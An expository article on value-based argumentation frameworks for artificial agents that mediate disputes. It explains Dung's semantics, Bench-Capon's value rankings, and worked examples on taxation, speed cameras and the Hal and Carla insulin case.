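# Value-based argumentation for artificial agents that resolve conflicts

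## What value-based argumentation is and which conflicts it suits

Value-based argumentation is a formal method for analysing disputes in which the parties may agree about the facts but disagree about what to do because they rank their values differently. It grew out of research on artificial intelligence and law. The user lists the arguments in a dispute, notes which ones attack which, and labels each with the value it serves, such as equality, safety or privacy. Whether an attack succeeds depends on how the person judging the dispute ranks those values. An artificial agent settling conflicts between people, organisations or other agents can use the method to compute what each party can accept and to state which preference an outcome depends on.

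Trevor Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002) introduced the method with a disagreement over income tax. One person wants to raise the tax to promote social equality, and another wants to leave it alone because enterprise deserves a reward. If each accepts the effects the other predicts, and both regard equality and enterprise as good, more evidence will not settle the disagreement. The first person can favour rewarding enterprise and still refuse to sacrifice equality for it. The two arguments conflict, yet neither person has a reason to withdraw. Bench-Capon explained this by saying that one argument can attack another without defeating it.

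### Audiences and direction of fit

The idea that an argument's force depends on who judges it comes from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, whose treatise on argumentation appeared in French in 1958. On its page for the English edition, *The New Rhetoric*, University of Notre Dame Press quotes their founding claim that argumentation is "relative to the audience to be influenced".

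Perelman came to this view after a study of justice that ended in scepticism, which he revisits twenty years later in *Justice and Justification* (Perelman, 1965). The study had concluded that people could use reason to check whether an act followed a rule, and whether the rule followed from the system of norms around it, but not to assess the value on which the system rested. A society that treated height as the highest merit could apply its rules consistently, and nothing within the system would show that anything was wrong. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca then spent ten years looking for a special logic of value judgements. They did not find one, but they found that people criticise and justify values with the same techniques they use for any choice or decision. Unlike a demonstration, which concerns the truth or falsity of a proposition, a justification concerns something practical, such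 as an action or a claim, and has to satisfy somebody.

When two conflicting values are both legitimate, people cannot settle the conflict by rejecting one as false, as they can with contradictory factual claims. According to *Values 1*, an entry on Perelman by the French research laboratory ICAR, they can only rank the values. Perelman's model for this was the courtroom, where both sides may present sound arguments and the judge still has to prefer one and explain why.

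Perelman's account leaves open how two people with the same information can disagree when neither has made an error of logic. Atkinson and Bench-Capon answer this in their 2020 survey chapter, *Value-based Argumentation*, using the philosopher John Searle's notion of "direction of fit". Beliefs have to fit the world, and the world has only one actual history, so a question about the past or present has a right answer, and letting one's wishes influence that answer is wishful thinking. A desire, by contrast, is satisfied when the world comes to fit it. Many futures are possible and our actions help to select one, so people can want different futures without anyone being mistaken.

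Searle (2011), in *¿Por qué no hay ninguna lógica deductiva de la razón práctica?*, the Spanish translation of a chapter from the 2001 book *Rationality in Action*, shows how much desires differ logically from beliefs. A person can rationally want to be in Berkeley right now and also want to be in Paris right now, knowing that one excludes the other, but nobody can knowingly and consistently believe both p and not-p. Someone who believes p, and believes that p implies q, is also committed to believing q, whereas someone who wants a less crowded subway carriage, and believes that killing the other passengers would produce one, is not committed to wanting them dead. In reasoning about action, then, the conclusion can remain open even when everyone accepts the premises.

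Searle's cases concern a single mind, and the formal method can represent these too. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) notes that different rankings may stand for perspectives within one agent as well as for different agents. Appeal courts show such conflicts between people. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that almost a fifth of US Supreme Court cases between 2000 and 2018 ended in a five-to-four split. Nobody concludes that the four dissenting judges were irrational. The minority explains its reasons in a written opinion, and where precedent does not force the result, the judges are partly deciding what the law should become.

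### Dung's argumentation framework

To compute anything from this, Bench-Capon needed a formal account of how arguments interact, and *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) had already supplied one. An argumentation framework is a pair ⟨AR, attacks⟩, where AR is a set of arguments and attacks ⊆ AR × AR is the set of ordered pairs (A, B) in which A attacks B. It can be drawn as a graph with arguments as points and attacks as arrows. Dung deliberately ignores what is inside an argument and considers only which arguments attack which.

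Dung's opening example is an exchange between two people whose countries are at war. The first says: my government cannot negotiate with yours, because yours does not recognise mine (call this i₁). The second replies that the first government does not recognise the second one either (a). The first answers that the other government is a terrorist government (i₂). Here i₁ and a attack each other, and i₂ attacks a. A few definitions settle who has won:

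- A set S of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- S *defends* an argument A if, for every argument that attacks A, some argument in S attacks that attacker.
- S is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is as large as possible, in the sense that no admissible set contains it and something more.
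- The *grounded extension* is the smallest set S that satisfies F(S) = S, where F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends.

In a finite framework, applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, until nothing changes gives the grounded extension. In the example, the empty set defends only i₂, which has no attacker. The set {i₂} defends i₁ as well, because i₂ attacks a. Applying F again adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {i₁, i₂}, which is also the only preferred extension.

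If we remove the remark about terrorism, two arguments remain, and they attack each other. Each defends itself by attacking the other, so there are two preferred extensions, {i₁} and {a}. The grounded extension is empty because neither argument is free of attackers. Dung's own example of this structure is the "Nixon diamond", in which Richard Nixon is presumably not a pacifist because he is a Republican, but presumably a pacifist because he is a Quaker. In the tax dispute, a cautious reasoner who uses the grounded rule accepts neither the rise nor the status quo, while a permissive reasoner who uses the preferred rule may accept either but has no basis for choosing between them.

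The problem can also arise among more than two arguments. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon's fuller 2003 statement of the theory, proves that any finite framework without self-attacking arguments that has two or more preferred extensions must contain a cycle of even length. Two arguments attacking each other form the shortest such cycle. More facts could settle the Nixon example, but in the tax example there are no facts left to find, so whatever breaks the tie has to come from outside the graph.

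### Adding values: attack and defeat

Bench-Capon adds a value for each argument and a ranking of values for each judge. A value-based argumentation framework (VAF) is a 5-tuple ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩. AR and attacks are as before. V is a non-empty set of values, and val is a function that maps each argument to the value that accepting it would promote or protect. P is the set of audiences, each of which is a ranking of V. With n values there are n! complete rankings, but P may contain only those that the actual parties hold.

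An argument A *defeats* an argument B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not rank val(B) above val(A). For someone who puts equality first, the enterprise argument's attack on the equality argument fails, while the reverse attack succeeds. Removing the failed attack leaves an ordinary Dung framework with a single preferred extension, which contains the equality argument for the rise. For someone who puts enterprise first, the preferred extension contains the enterprise argument instead. In both cases, the analyst can identify the one preference that broke the tie.

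The definition favours the attacker when neither argument's value is ranked above the other's. An attack between two arguments with the same value always succeeds. In the 2003 version, which allows incomplete rankings, an attack also succeeds if the audience has never compared the two values. *From Contexts to Values* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026), a study of what the method can represent, rules out such gaps by requiring every audience to rank all the values strictly. Where gaps are allowed, leaving one is not a neutral choice for an agent's designer. If the designer does not know whether a party puts privacy above safety and leaves the two unranked, a one-way attack by a safety argument on a privacy argument will succeed.

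Bench-Capon's smallest illustration has three arguments and two values with no names except "red" and "blue". The same pattern is easier to follow with some tax policy in it. Take these arguments:

- C (enterprise): small firms should pay a lower rate, because that would help people start businesses.
- B (enterprise): a lower rate for small firms would penalise any firm that grew past the threshold. B attacks C.
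- A (equality): the owners of small firms are mostly the poorer ones, and refusing them relief would widen the gap. A attacks B.

Without values, Dung's rules give {A, C} because A has no attacker and defends C by defeating B. With values, the result depends on how the judge ranks them.

| | Equality ranked first | Enterprise ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| A's attack on B | succeeds | fails |
| B's attack on C | succeeds (same value) | succeeds (same value) |
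| Accepted arguments | A and C | A and B |

The party that cares most about equality supports the lower rate, and the party that cares most about enterprise opposes it, even though the argument for the lower rate appeals to enterprise. Guessing each party's position from its favourite value would give the opposite result, which is a fair reason for computing it. Argument A survives under both rankings, so Bench-Capon calls it "objectively acceptable", while B and C are only "subjectively acceptable". The enterprise-first party accepts A but denies that it is strong enough to overturn B.

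Values can also resolve disputes in which arguments attack one another in a cycle. If C also attacks A, the three arguments form a cycle, and none of them is acceptable under Dung's rules. But an audience that puts equality first discards C's attack on A and still accepts A and C, while an audience that puts enterprise first discards A's attack on B and still accepts A and B. Bench-Capon proves more generally that if no cycle consists entirely of arguments with the same value, each complete ranking of the values yields exactly one preferred extension, which is never empty.

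However, the result depends on which arguments attack which. If B also attacks A in the original example, the enterprise-first party rejects A and accepts only B. The definition doesn't specify which attacks to include, so the analyst needs a separate scheme for practical arguments to decide that.

Bench-Capon's audience is only a ranking of values, whereas Perelman's, as the University of Notre Dame Press page explains, also helps to determine what counts as a fact and what counts as reasonable. Factual arguments receive a special value, "fact" or "truth", which every audience must rank above all others. This rule prevents wishful thinking. If the parties establish that the tax rise would bring in no money, the equality argument for it fails even for the person who prizes equality most. But the rule also assumes that the parties agree on the facts, and in a bitter conflict they often don't.

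### Conflicts that suit the method, and some that do not

Bench-Capon's *Agreeing to Differ* sorts disagreements by their cause. One party may lack a crucial piece of information, be unable to draw an inference from it, or refuse to accept what the other has shown. These disagreements call for education, explanation and goodwill, and ranking values will not resolve them. Value-based argumentation is for the disagreement that remains between honest and competent people who agree on the facts. Bench-Capon's example is university funding in Britain. Academics argue that standards will fall without more money. The government answers that more money means higher taxes, and considers this enough to defeat the academics' argument. The academics accept that the answer attacks their argument but deny that it defeats it.

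The method also needs a setting where somebody has to give reasons. A court is the clearest case, since it must justify its verdict to the parties, other judges and the public. If nobody will ask for reasons, a vote or a coin toss is simpler. It also helps to have few values. Bench-Capon expects many disputes to need only two, in which case a single preference between them decides many attacks. If every argument has its own value, ranking the values amounts to ranking the arguments, and no argument that has an attacker is guaranteed to survive under every ranking.

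Value-based argumentation does not help resolve a purely factual dispute. Suppose one economist argues that a tax rise will bring in revenue, and another argues that it will drive firms abroad and bring in none. Both arguments have the value "truth", and attacks between arguments of equal value succeed, so each defeats the other. As in the Nixon diamond, no audience's ranking of values can decide between them. The agent should look for data instead.

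The method can also fail when an attack's success depends on circumstances. Sadowski and Chudziak give the example of a safety argument that defeats a cost argument during an incident but not during routine planning. The analyst can handle this single attack by using one ranking for incidents and another for planning, but that may not work when several attacks interact. Suppose x attacks y, y attacks z and z attacks x, and all three attacks succeed during an incident. Each attacker's value must then rank at least as high as its target's. With a strict ranking, this is possible only if x, y and z share one value. But attacks between arguments with the same value succeed under every ranking, so if x's attack on y fails during routine planning, no choice of values and rankings can reproduce both situations.

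Sadowski and Chudziak also measured how often this kind of obstacle arises, by enumerating or randomly sampling small frameworks and checking which ones a VAF could reproduce. With three arguments and one set of circumstances, a VAF could reproduce about 55 per cent of them. With two sets of circumstances the share fell to 10.5 per cent, and with five arguments and two sets it was about 0.003 per cent. These percentages are little evidence of how often a working agent would hit the problem, because random graphs are not real disputes, and Sadowski and Chudziak themselves call their sampling a null model. The ring of three is more worrying, because it is small enough to turn up in practice. Designers should check for it if their agent works under rules that change from one procedural stage to the next.

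Value-based argumentation is less suited to conflicts about amounts, because a ranking of values doesn't represent how much of each is at stake. If an argument citing a trivial gain in equality attacks one citing a ruinous loss of enterprise, the first argument prevails for anyone who ranks equality first, unless something else intervenes. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) addresses this by giving each agent its own weights for how strongly a proposition promotes or violates each value, and a tolerance level that the effect must reach before the agent treats it as relevant. Someone has to obtain all those weights, whereas a VAF needs only each party's ranking of the values.

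### The comparison with bargaining over utilities

When a conflict is only about amounts, as in dividing a sum of money, bargaining theory is the more natural tool. It starts from utilities, which are numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each party, and from what each party gets if talks fail. A rule then selects an outcome. The best-known rule, the Nash bargaining solution, selects the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over failure. Suppose the tax could rise by anything from 0 to 10 points, a rise of t points is worth t to the first party and 10 − t to the second, and failure is worth nothing to either. The product t(10 − t) is largest at t = 5, so the solution is a rise of five points.

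A VAF with only the two original arguments cannot produce that answer. Under either ranking, it returns one party's whole position, and it can return a five-point rise only if somebody writes an argument for it. The bargaining calculation, however, does not represent equality or enterprise. Its numbers would be the same if the first party had merely bet on a high tax. If the rise turned out to do nothing for equality, the calculation would still give five until somebody supplied new utilities. In a VAF, an argument stating the new fact would attack the one that assumed the rise promoted equality, and anyone could see which conclusion had lost its support.

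According to ICAR, Perelman consistently rejected any "calculus of values", including Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures and pains, so he would have objected to expressing values as numbers. His position seems too strong as a guide to practice, since people put prices on things they care about every day and often do it well enough. The mathematics of argumentation is also closer to game theory than this dispute suggests. Dung showed that one kind of extension, a conflict-free set of arguments that attacks every argument outside it, coincides with the stable solutions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had defined for games with many players. In practice, the parties have to supply utilities for game theory, but reasons and a ranking of values for value-based argumentation.

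Many conflicts need both value-based argumentation and a way to settle specific details. Neighbours who quarrel about night-time building work may rank sleep and livelihood differently, but they also have to agree on an hour when the drilling stops. Their rankings can explain why one of them wants a limit and the other resists it, but don't determine whether that limit should be ten o'clock or eleven.

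## Turning a dispute into arguments, attacks and values

A value-based argumentation framework starts from a list of arguments and attacks, which an analyst has to write. People in a dispute seldom state whole arguments. A neighbour who complains about night-time drilling may say only that people need their sleep, so the analyst has to work out what the neighbour wants done and what it would achieve. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and their co-workers have developed a procedure that relies less on the analyst's judgement. The analyst builds a small model of what each action could lead to, marks the values that each outcome helps or harms, and uses rules to derive the arguments and attacks from the model.

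### The practical reasoning scheme and its critical questions

The procedure relies on an argumentation scheme, a pattern of everyday reasoning whose conclusion stands until someone raises a good challenge to it. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton had already described such a pattern for action: an agent has goal G, doing A would be enough to achieve G, and so the agent ought to do A. But if a critic points out that some other action would achieve G too, this scheme gives no reason to prefer either one, as Atkinson and Bench-Capon note in their survey chapter. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, use a version with a value in it:

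- In circumstances R,
- we should do A,
- to reach new circumstances S,
- which realise goal G
- and promote value V.

In a proposal to install speed cameras, R is that many motorists speed and too many people die on the roads. A is installing the cameras, and S is everything that would then be true: motorists slow down, deaths fall, and cameras record where people drive. G is the part of S that the proposer wants, fewer deaths, and V, life, is the reason for wanting it. Because the scheme separates these elements, an opponent can say which one is wrong. The scheme also has a negative version, in which we should not do A because it would bring about something that demotes V.

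Each scheme comes with critical questions, which are standard ways to challenge an argument of that type. This scheme has seventeen, and the table uses their numbers from the literature.

| What the question challenges | Questions |
|---|---|
| The facts | Are the circumstances as described (1), and are they even possible (12)? Is the action possible (13)? |
| The consequences | Will the action have the stated consequences (2), and will they achieve the goal (3)? Are those consequences (14) and that goal (15) possible at all? Is there another way to reach the same consequences (5) or the same goal (6)? |
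| The values | Does the goal promote the value (4), and is the value a legitimate one (16)? Is there another way to promote it (7)? Does a side effect harm that value (8) or a different one (9)? Does the action promote some other value (10), or rule out an action that would (11)? |
| What others will do | Will the other agents play their part (17)? |

The order in which an agent asks these questions matters. *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2007) distinguishes three stages. Questions 2 to 4 and 12 to 16 belong to the first, when the parties are still deciding what is relevant and what could lead to what. Questions 1 and 17 then establish the parties' current situation and how others will behave. Questions 5 to 11 compare the options, and only this last stage requires a ranking of values. Question 10 is unusual because it challenges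 the proposer's stated reason without opposing the proposal. If cameras also make people more law-abiding, for example, that is a further reason to install them.

### A model of states and actions

The critical questions prompt an analyst to look for objections, but two analysts could still come back with different ones. To make the search systematic, Atkinson and Bench-Capon tied the scheme to an action-based alternating transition system (AATS), a structure that Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek had devised for systems in which several agents act at once. Adding values gives an AATS+V, which has these parts:

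- Q is a set of states, and q₀ is the current one. Φ is a set of propositions, and π(q) gives the propositions that are true in state q.
- Ag is a set of agents, and Acᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. A joint action j contains one action from each agent.
- ρ(α) gives the states in which an agent can perform action α.
- τ(q, j) is the state that results when the agents perform j in state q.
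- V is a set of values, and δ(q, q′, v) is +, − or = depending on whether the move from q to q′ promotes value v, demotes it or does neither.

The signs belong to moves between states because the same state can be a gain or a loss, depending on the state before it. *States, goals and values*, a 2016 revision of the scheme, gives the example of having $100, which promotes wealth only for someone who currently has less.

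Agent i then has an argument for doing α if some joint action that includes α leads from q₀ to a state q′ in which a relevant proposition has changed and δ(q₀, q′, v) is + for some value v. The agent chooses only its own part of the joint action, so it may not get the result it wants. This is why the list needed question 17. This dependence on other agents also makes the model suitable for bargaining situations such as the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse.

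These models grow quickly. With n propositions there are up to 2ⁿ states, and k agents with m actions each have mᵏ joint actions, so the analyst should include only what the parties are arguing about. The original scheme considers only the next state. *Taking the Long View* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon) extends it to later consequences. An agent would need this extension if, for example, one party objected to a harmless first step because of what it might lead to.

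### The speed-camera dispute

In *Semantic Models for Policy Deliberation* (2011), Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues work through a full example about how to reduce road deaths in the UK. They imagine that the government has published a Green Paper, which invites opinions before the government commits to a policy, and they extend the model as replies come in.

The first reply proposes speed cameras, which would slow traffic and so save lives. Modelling this proposal takes two agents, the government and motorists, and one value, life (L). Other people doubt that slower traffic means fewer deaths, so the model gains a third agent, "nature", which determines whether deaths actually fall. Supporters of the cameras answer that obeying the law is worthwhile even if it saves nobody, which adds the value of compliance (C). If motorists ignore the cameras, fines will bring in more than expected,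 which promotes another value, the budget (B). A group that doubts cameras will work proposes driver education, which would exceed the budget but save lives even among people who kept speeding, because they would control their cars better. Finally, civil liberties groups object that cameras reveal people's movements, which adds freedom (F).

The finished model allows six joint actions from the current state:

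| Government | Motorists | Deaths | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| does nothing | keep speeding | stay high | – | – |
| installs cameras | keep speeding | stay high | B | F |
| installs cameras | slow down | fall | L, C | F |
| installs cameras | slow down | stay high | C | F |
| educates drivers | slow down | fall | L, C | B |
| educates drivers | keep speeding | fall | L | B |

Three government actions, two responses from motorists and two from nature could combine in twelve ways, but the model includes only six. It has no row in which education fails to reduce deaths. The model therefore assumes that education reduces deaths, as the people who proposed it claimed, so they avoid a factual challenge that the supporters of cameras have to answer. An agent mediating between the two groups should add the missing row.

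The arguments come directly from the last two columns. Each value that an action might promote gives an argument for it, so there are three arguments for cameras (life, compliance and budget) and two for education (life and compliance). Each value that an action would demote gives an argument against it, so there is a freedom objection to cameras and a budget objection to education. The attacks follow three rules:

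- An objection attacks every argument for the action that it opposes.
- Arguments for different actions attack each other, because the government has to choose.
- A factual objection attacks every argument that depends on the opposite being true.

Three objections are factual. Motorists may not slow down, which would undermine the life and compliance arguments for cameras and the compliance argument for education. Slower traffic may not reduce deaths, which would undermine the life argument for cameras. Or motorists may slow down, in which case there will be no extra fines and the budget argument for cameras fails. Ranking values cannot settle these questions, so Atkinson and colleagues suggest using pilot studies, accident statistics and experience in other countries. For their example, they assume that motorists slow down and deaths fall. That removes the budget argument for cameras and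 leaves four proposals and two objections.

For an audience that ranks the values in the order B, L, F, C, the budget objection defeats both arguments for education. The freedom objection defeats the compliance argument for cameras but not the life argument, because this audience ranks life above freedom. The government should therefore install cameras to save lives. The freedom objection remains in the accepted set, since no argument has defeated it. Atkinson and colleagues call such an argument "ineffective" and regard it as a point where the policy is vulnerable. A mediating agent should also report it, so that the civil liberties groups know that nobody refuted their objection and that they lost because this audience prefers life to freedom.

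The same rules give these results for three rankings. The last column shows what happens if motorists keep speeding.

| Ranking | Motorists slow down, deaths fall | Motorists keep speeding |
|---|---|---|
| B, L, F, C | cameras, to save lives | cameras, for the fines |
| B, F, L, C | nothing | cameras, for the fines |
| F, L, B, C | driver education | driver education |

In the second row, each objection defeats both arguments for the action it opposes, so the government has no proposal it can accept. In the third row, the freedom objection defeats the arguments for cameras, but the budget objection does not defeat the life argument for education. Both the 2011 paper and the survey chapter print this last ranking as F, B, L, C, which must be a mistake, because with budget above life, the budget objection would defeat that argument too and the government would again have no proposal it could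 accept.

The second row also shows why the agent has to settle the facts first. A party that puts budget first and freedom second accepts cameras only if they don't slow anyone down, because they make money only in that case. If the agent asked that party for its ranking but guessed whether motorists would slow down, it could easily announce the wrong position.

If motorists slow down and deaths fall, four of the 24 possible rankings of the four values favour cameras, four favour education, four favour neither, and twelve produce a tie between cameras and education. The ties occur whenever life or compliance comes first. There is then an argument from the top value for each measure, and the two arguments attack each other. Bench-Capon's guarantee of a single preferred extension doesn't apply, because it excludes cycles of arguments that all have the same value. Atkinson and colleagues discuss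 a tie of this kind and lean towards education, since it lets the government save lives without intruding on privacy. But choosing education means overriding the budget objection, just as choosing cameras means overriding the freedom objection. It would be fairer to choose the action that sacrifices whichever of freedom and budget the party ranks lower.

### Choosing the list of values

Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat the choice of values as part of formulating the problem. Analysts still commonly make a new list of values for each problem, as in the speed-camera example, but they can instead take a general list from psychology. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's survey chapter mentions two attempts to do this. One uses Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which include conformity, tradition and security. The other, Bench-Capon's *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, uses Abraham Maslow's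 hierarchy of needs.

A general list has some appeal for an agent that settles conflicts, because no party can complain that the other side tailored it, and the agent can reuse it in the next dispute. However, its categories may be too broad. Suppose the analyst files both life and freedom under "wellbeing". The freedom objection and the life argument for cameras now have the same value, so the attack succeeds under every ranking, and the argument that cameras save lives becomes indefensible. Only people who rank compliance above wellbeing can still support cameras. The labels have produced this result, even though nobody has argued that privacy matters more than life. Maslow's list carries a further risk because it comes in an order, with basic needs such as food and safety first. An agent that adopts this order has already ranked the values, which it was supposed to ask the parties to do.

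Leaving out a value can distort the result as much as merging two. If the analyst omits freedom, the freedom objection disappears, and none of the six rankings of the other three values rules out cameras. Cameras win if budget comes first and tie with education otherwise. If the analyst omits budget instead, no ranking rules out education. In either case, the agent could correctly report that its favoured option is defensible from every point of view in the model.

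It can also be unclear whether something is a value. *The Value of Values* (Atkinson and Wyner, 2013) reports a definition of values as beliefs about what is desirable that motivate people, apply across situations, serve as standards for judging behaviour and are ordered by importance. The budget fits this definition poorly, since a limit on one year's spending hardly applies across situations. Atkinson and colleagues rank it above life because they regard it as a hard constraint, presumably not because they think money matters more than lives. But if the money doesn't exist, education is impossible (question 13) and should be removed for every audience. If the government could find the money, a party that puts life first can keep education as an option. The 2011 paper treats extra traffic police in both ways. In one passage they are an over-budget option like education, which parties who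 want more police could still defend, and in another the analyst may discard them as infeasible before the ranking begins.

The best protection is to get the values from the parties and then test the list. Parmenides, the web tool for which Atkinson and colleagues designed their model, takes members of the public through a policy one element at a time and asks whether the values are worth promoting and whether the goals would promote them. *A Model-Based Critique Tool for Policy Deliberation* (Wyner, Wardeh and colleagues, 2012) reverses the roles, with a citizen making the proposal and a software agent using the model to criticise it. Where the parties have already put their views in writing, the analyst can extract arguments from the documents, as *Populating an Online Consultation Tool* (Pulfrey-Taylor, Henthorn and colleagues) does with comments on public policy. Language models can now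 help with this. With four values, it is then easy to run all 24 rankings. If an option survives every ranking, or an argument fails under every ranking, this may reflect real agreement, but the analyst should first check that every party's objection has a value of its own.

### Arguments that serve several values

Speed cameras may both save lives and increase compliance. The speed-camera model represents this with a separate argument for each value, which keeps the definition of defeat simple but prevents the model from combining the two arguments' strength. If a party ranks freedom above both life and compliance, the freedom objection defeats each argument separately, even if the party would give up some privacy to gain both.

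The obvious alternative is a single argument with two values. Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, show that the usual definition of defeat then stops working, because it compares one value with one other. If argument A promotes red, argument B promotes both red and blue, and they attack each other, the definition doesn't determine whether B should win for promoting more. Their solution is to reverse the labelling. Instead of giving each argument a value, a function arg(v) gives the set of arguments that promote value v, and a preference between two values becomes a comparison between two sets. "Life matters more than compliance" could then mean any of the following:

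- Every argument for life outranks every argument for compliance.
- At least one argument for life outranks every argument for compliance.
- Every argument for life outranks at least one argument for compliance.

Suppose an argument for cameras promotes life and compliance, while an argument for education promotes only life. The first reading is impossible because the camera argument would have to outrank itself. The third is also impossible because the camera argument is the only one for compliance. The second reading is possible only if education outranks cameras. Cameras would then rank lower because they also promote compliance, which no party would accept as an account of its own preferences.

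The second and third readings also differ in how they treat values that nobody has mentioned. Kaci and van der Torre's method for the second ranks each argument as high as the stated preferences allow, and their method for the third ranks it as low as they allow. In one of their examples, B and C attack each other, and the only stated preference places another argument's value above B's. C defeats B under the second reading, but they defeat each other under the third. A designer who wants several values per argument therefore must make two choices that the parties will probably never see. One value per argument is cruder, but it is easier to explain and seems the better default.

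### Disagreement about what serves a value

A VAF uses a single function to assign values to arguments for all parties, but real parties may not agree on the assignment. Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues point out in *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions* that agents can share a value and disagree about what constitutes it.

*States, goals and values* illustrates this with two women, Mary and Jane, who are each offered a job that would make them rich and famous but take them to Australia, away from their partners. Suppose both rank happiness above money. Jane goes because she thinks success will make her happy, while Mary stays because she thinks separation will make her unhappy. Their choices differ even though their rankings are the same, so the 2016 paper replaces the plain + or − on each move with rules that belong to each party, such as "being separated from my partner demotes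 happiness". Mary can then ask Jane whether she will really be happy in a long-distance relationship, and Jane can ask Mary whether she will regret giving up the job. If each persuades the other, moving both promotes and demotes happiness, and they must also decide which rule takes priority.

The rules can also include thresholds. A worker might count extra pay as promoting money only while income is below a target. This gives the method a limited way to represent amounts.

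The speed-camera dispute contains a similar disagreement, since some people will say that the cameras' real purpose is to raise money. Atkinson and colleagues leave this objection out because it challenges the justification for cameras, not the decision to install them. That is reasonable for a government choosing a policy, but less so for an agent that needs two parties to accept a settlement. A motorist who believes the cameras exist to collect fines will not accept the life argument for them, however highly they rank life. The agent should evaluate each party's ranking using that party's own rules, and tell the parties when they think the same action serves different values.

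A difference of this kind can sometimes end a deadlock. In another example from *States, goals and values*, two trains run on separate tracks that share a narrow tunnel, and both rank safety above progress. When both are waiting at the tunnel, each has a reason to stay, so neither moves. Suppose the eastbound train counts entering the tunnel as progress only when it knows it is safe. It still has no argument for moving. But if the westbound train knows this rule, it can be confident that the other will wait, so it can go through.

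## Working out what each party can accept

Once an analyst has written a dispute down as arguments, attacks and values, an agent can take one party's ranking and compute which arguments that party should accept. The standard example concerns two diabetics, Hal and Carla. Hal loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before he collapses into a coma he hurries to Carla's house, finds that she is out, goes in and uses some of her insulin. Was he justified, and does he owe her compensation? Bench-Capon took the case from the legal theorists Jules Coleman and George Christie, and begins with four arguments:

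- A (life): Hal was justified, because people may use someone else's property to save their own lives.
- B (property): It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights. B attacks A.
- C (property): If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. C attacks B.
- D (life): Hal could have taken the insulin even if he had been too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty, so he has no duty to pay. D attacks C.

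Coleman's version stops at C and concludes that Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it. Christie did not want to insist on payment, and added D.

### The procedure for one ranking

The agent works through four steps:

1. Delete every attack that fails for this party, which means every attack on an argument whose value the party ranks above the attacker's.
2. Accept every argument that now has no attacker.
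3. Remove every argument that an accepted argument attacks, together with the removed argument's own attacks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on what is left, until step 2 finds nothing new to accept.

Hal's case needs two rounds under either ranking:

| | Life first | Property first |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that fails | B on A | D on C |
| Accepted in round one | A, D | C, D |
| Removed | C | B |
| Accepted in round two | B | A |
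| Final set | A, B, D | A, C, D |

Both parties accept A, so they agree that Hal may take the insulin. They disagree about B and C, and therefore about whether he has to pay. Without values, D would defeat C, so B would survive and defeat A. Christie's attempt to spare Hal from paying would then leave him without a justification for taking the insulin.

The life-first party accepts both A and B, although B attacks A. Dunne and Atkinson point out in *Properties of Random VAFs and Implications for Efficient Algorithms* that the definitions allow this whenever the party's ranking cancels the attack. This makes sense here because the party thinks that infringing property rights is wrong, but that this wrong does not outweigh a life. A designer has to be careful when turning accepted arguments into instructions, because an agent that read B as "Hal must not touch the insulin" would give the life-first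 party contradictory advice.

### Why there is only one answer

Bench-Capon's guarantee of a single, non-empty answer holds when the party has ranked all the values and no cycle of attacks stays within a single value. Dunne, in *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation*, proves the main part by supposing that a cycle survives step 1. Every attack in it succeeds, so each attacker's value ranks at least as high as its target's. The ranking therefore never rises from attacker to target, and because the cycle returns to its starting point, it never falls either. All the arguments in the cycle therefore have the same value, which the condition rules out.

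The graph that remains after step 1 therefore has no cycles. A finite graph without cycles always contains an argument with no attacker, because if every argument had one, tracing attackers backwards would eventually lead back to an argument already visited. So step 2 always yields an argument to accept while any remain. The agent never has a choice to make, so there is only one answer. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add that the grounded and preferred extensions coincide in this case, so the designer need not decide between a cautious rule and a permissive one.

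Both conditions matter in practice. If a party has not compared equality with enterprise, the two arguments in the tax dispute defeat each other, and step 2 accepts neither. The same happens under every ranking if two arguments with the same value attack each other. In either case, the procedure stops early and leaves both arguments undecided, along with any argument whose acceptance depends on them. If such a cycle of attacks stands alone, the preferred rule allows a choice between two sets when the number of arguments is even, but accepts none of them when it is odd.

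Bench-Capon regards an even cycle as a dilemma that people should resolve before they argue about what to do, and an odd one as a kind of paradox. He considers a cycle within one value a sure sign of faulty reasoning. This seems too harsh, because the tie between cameras and driver education in the speed-camera dispute comes from such a cycle, and nobody there has reasoned badly. The agent should report that both options remain open to the party. Bench-Capon showed in early work with Paul Dunne that these cycles are easy to find. The agent sorts the arguments by value and looks for cycles within each group.

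### What the parties can agree on without changing their rankings

An argument is *objectively acceptable* if it survives the procedure under every ranking, only *subjectively acceptable* if it survives under some rankings but not others, and *indefensible* if it survives under none.

Some papers also count objectively acceptable arguments as subjectively acceptable, since they too are acceptable under at least one ranking. "Objective" here means only that no ranking of the listed values would lead a party to reject the argument, not that the argument is morally true.

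A and D are objectively acceptable in Hal's case, while B and C are subjectively acceptable. A mediating agent can therefore treat Hal's right to take the insulin as settled without asking either party for its ranking, which a party may prefer to keep private. Whether Hal owes compensation still has to be decided, perhaps by negotiation or by combining the two rankings, but the parties can now see that the answer depends only on whether life or property ranks higher.

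The parties accept A for different reasons. Someone who puts life first disregards B, while someone who puts property first takes B seriously but accepts C's reply to it. C's attack on B succeeds under any ranking because the two arguments have the same value. Bench-Capon concludes that debaters who want to make an argument objectively acceptable by attacking an objection to it should use an argument with the same value as the objection.

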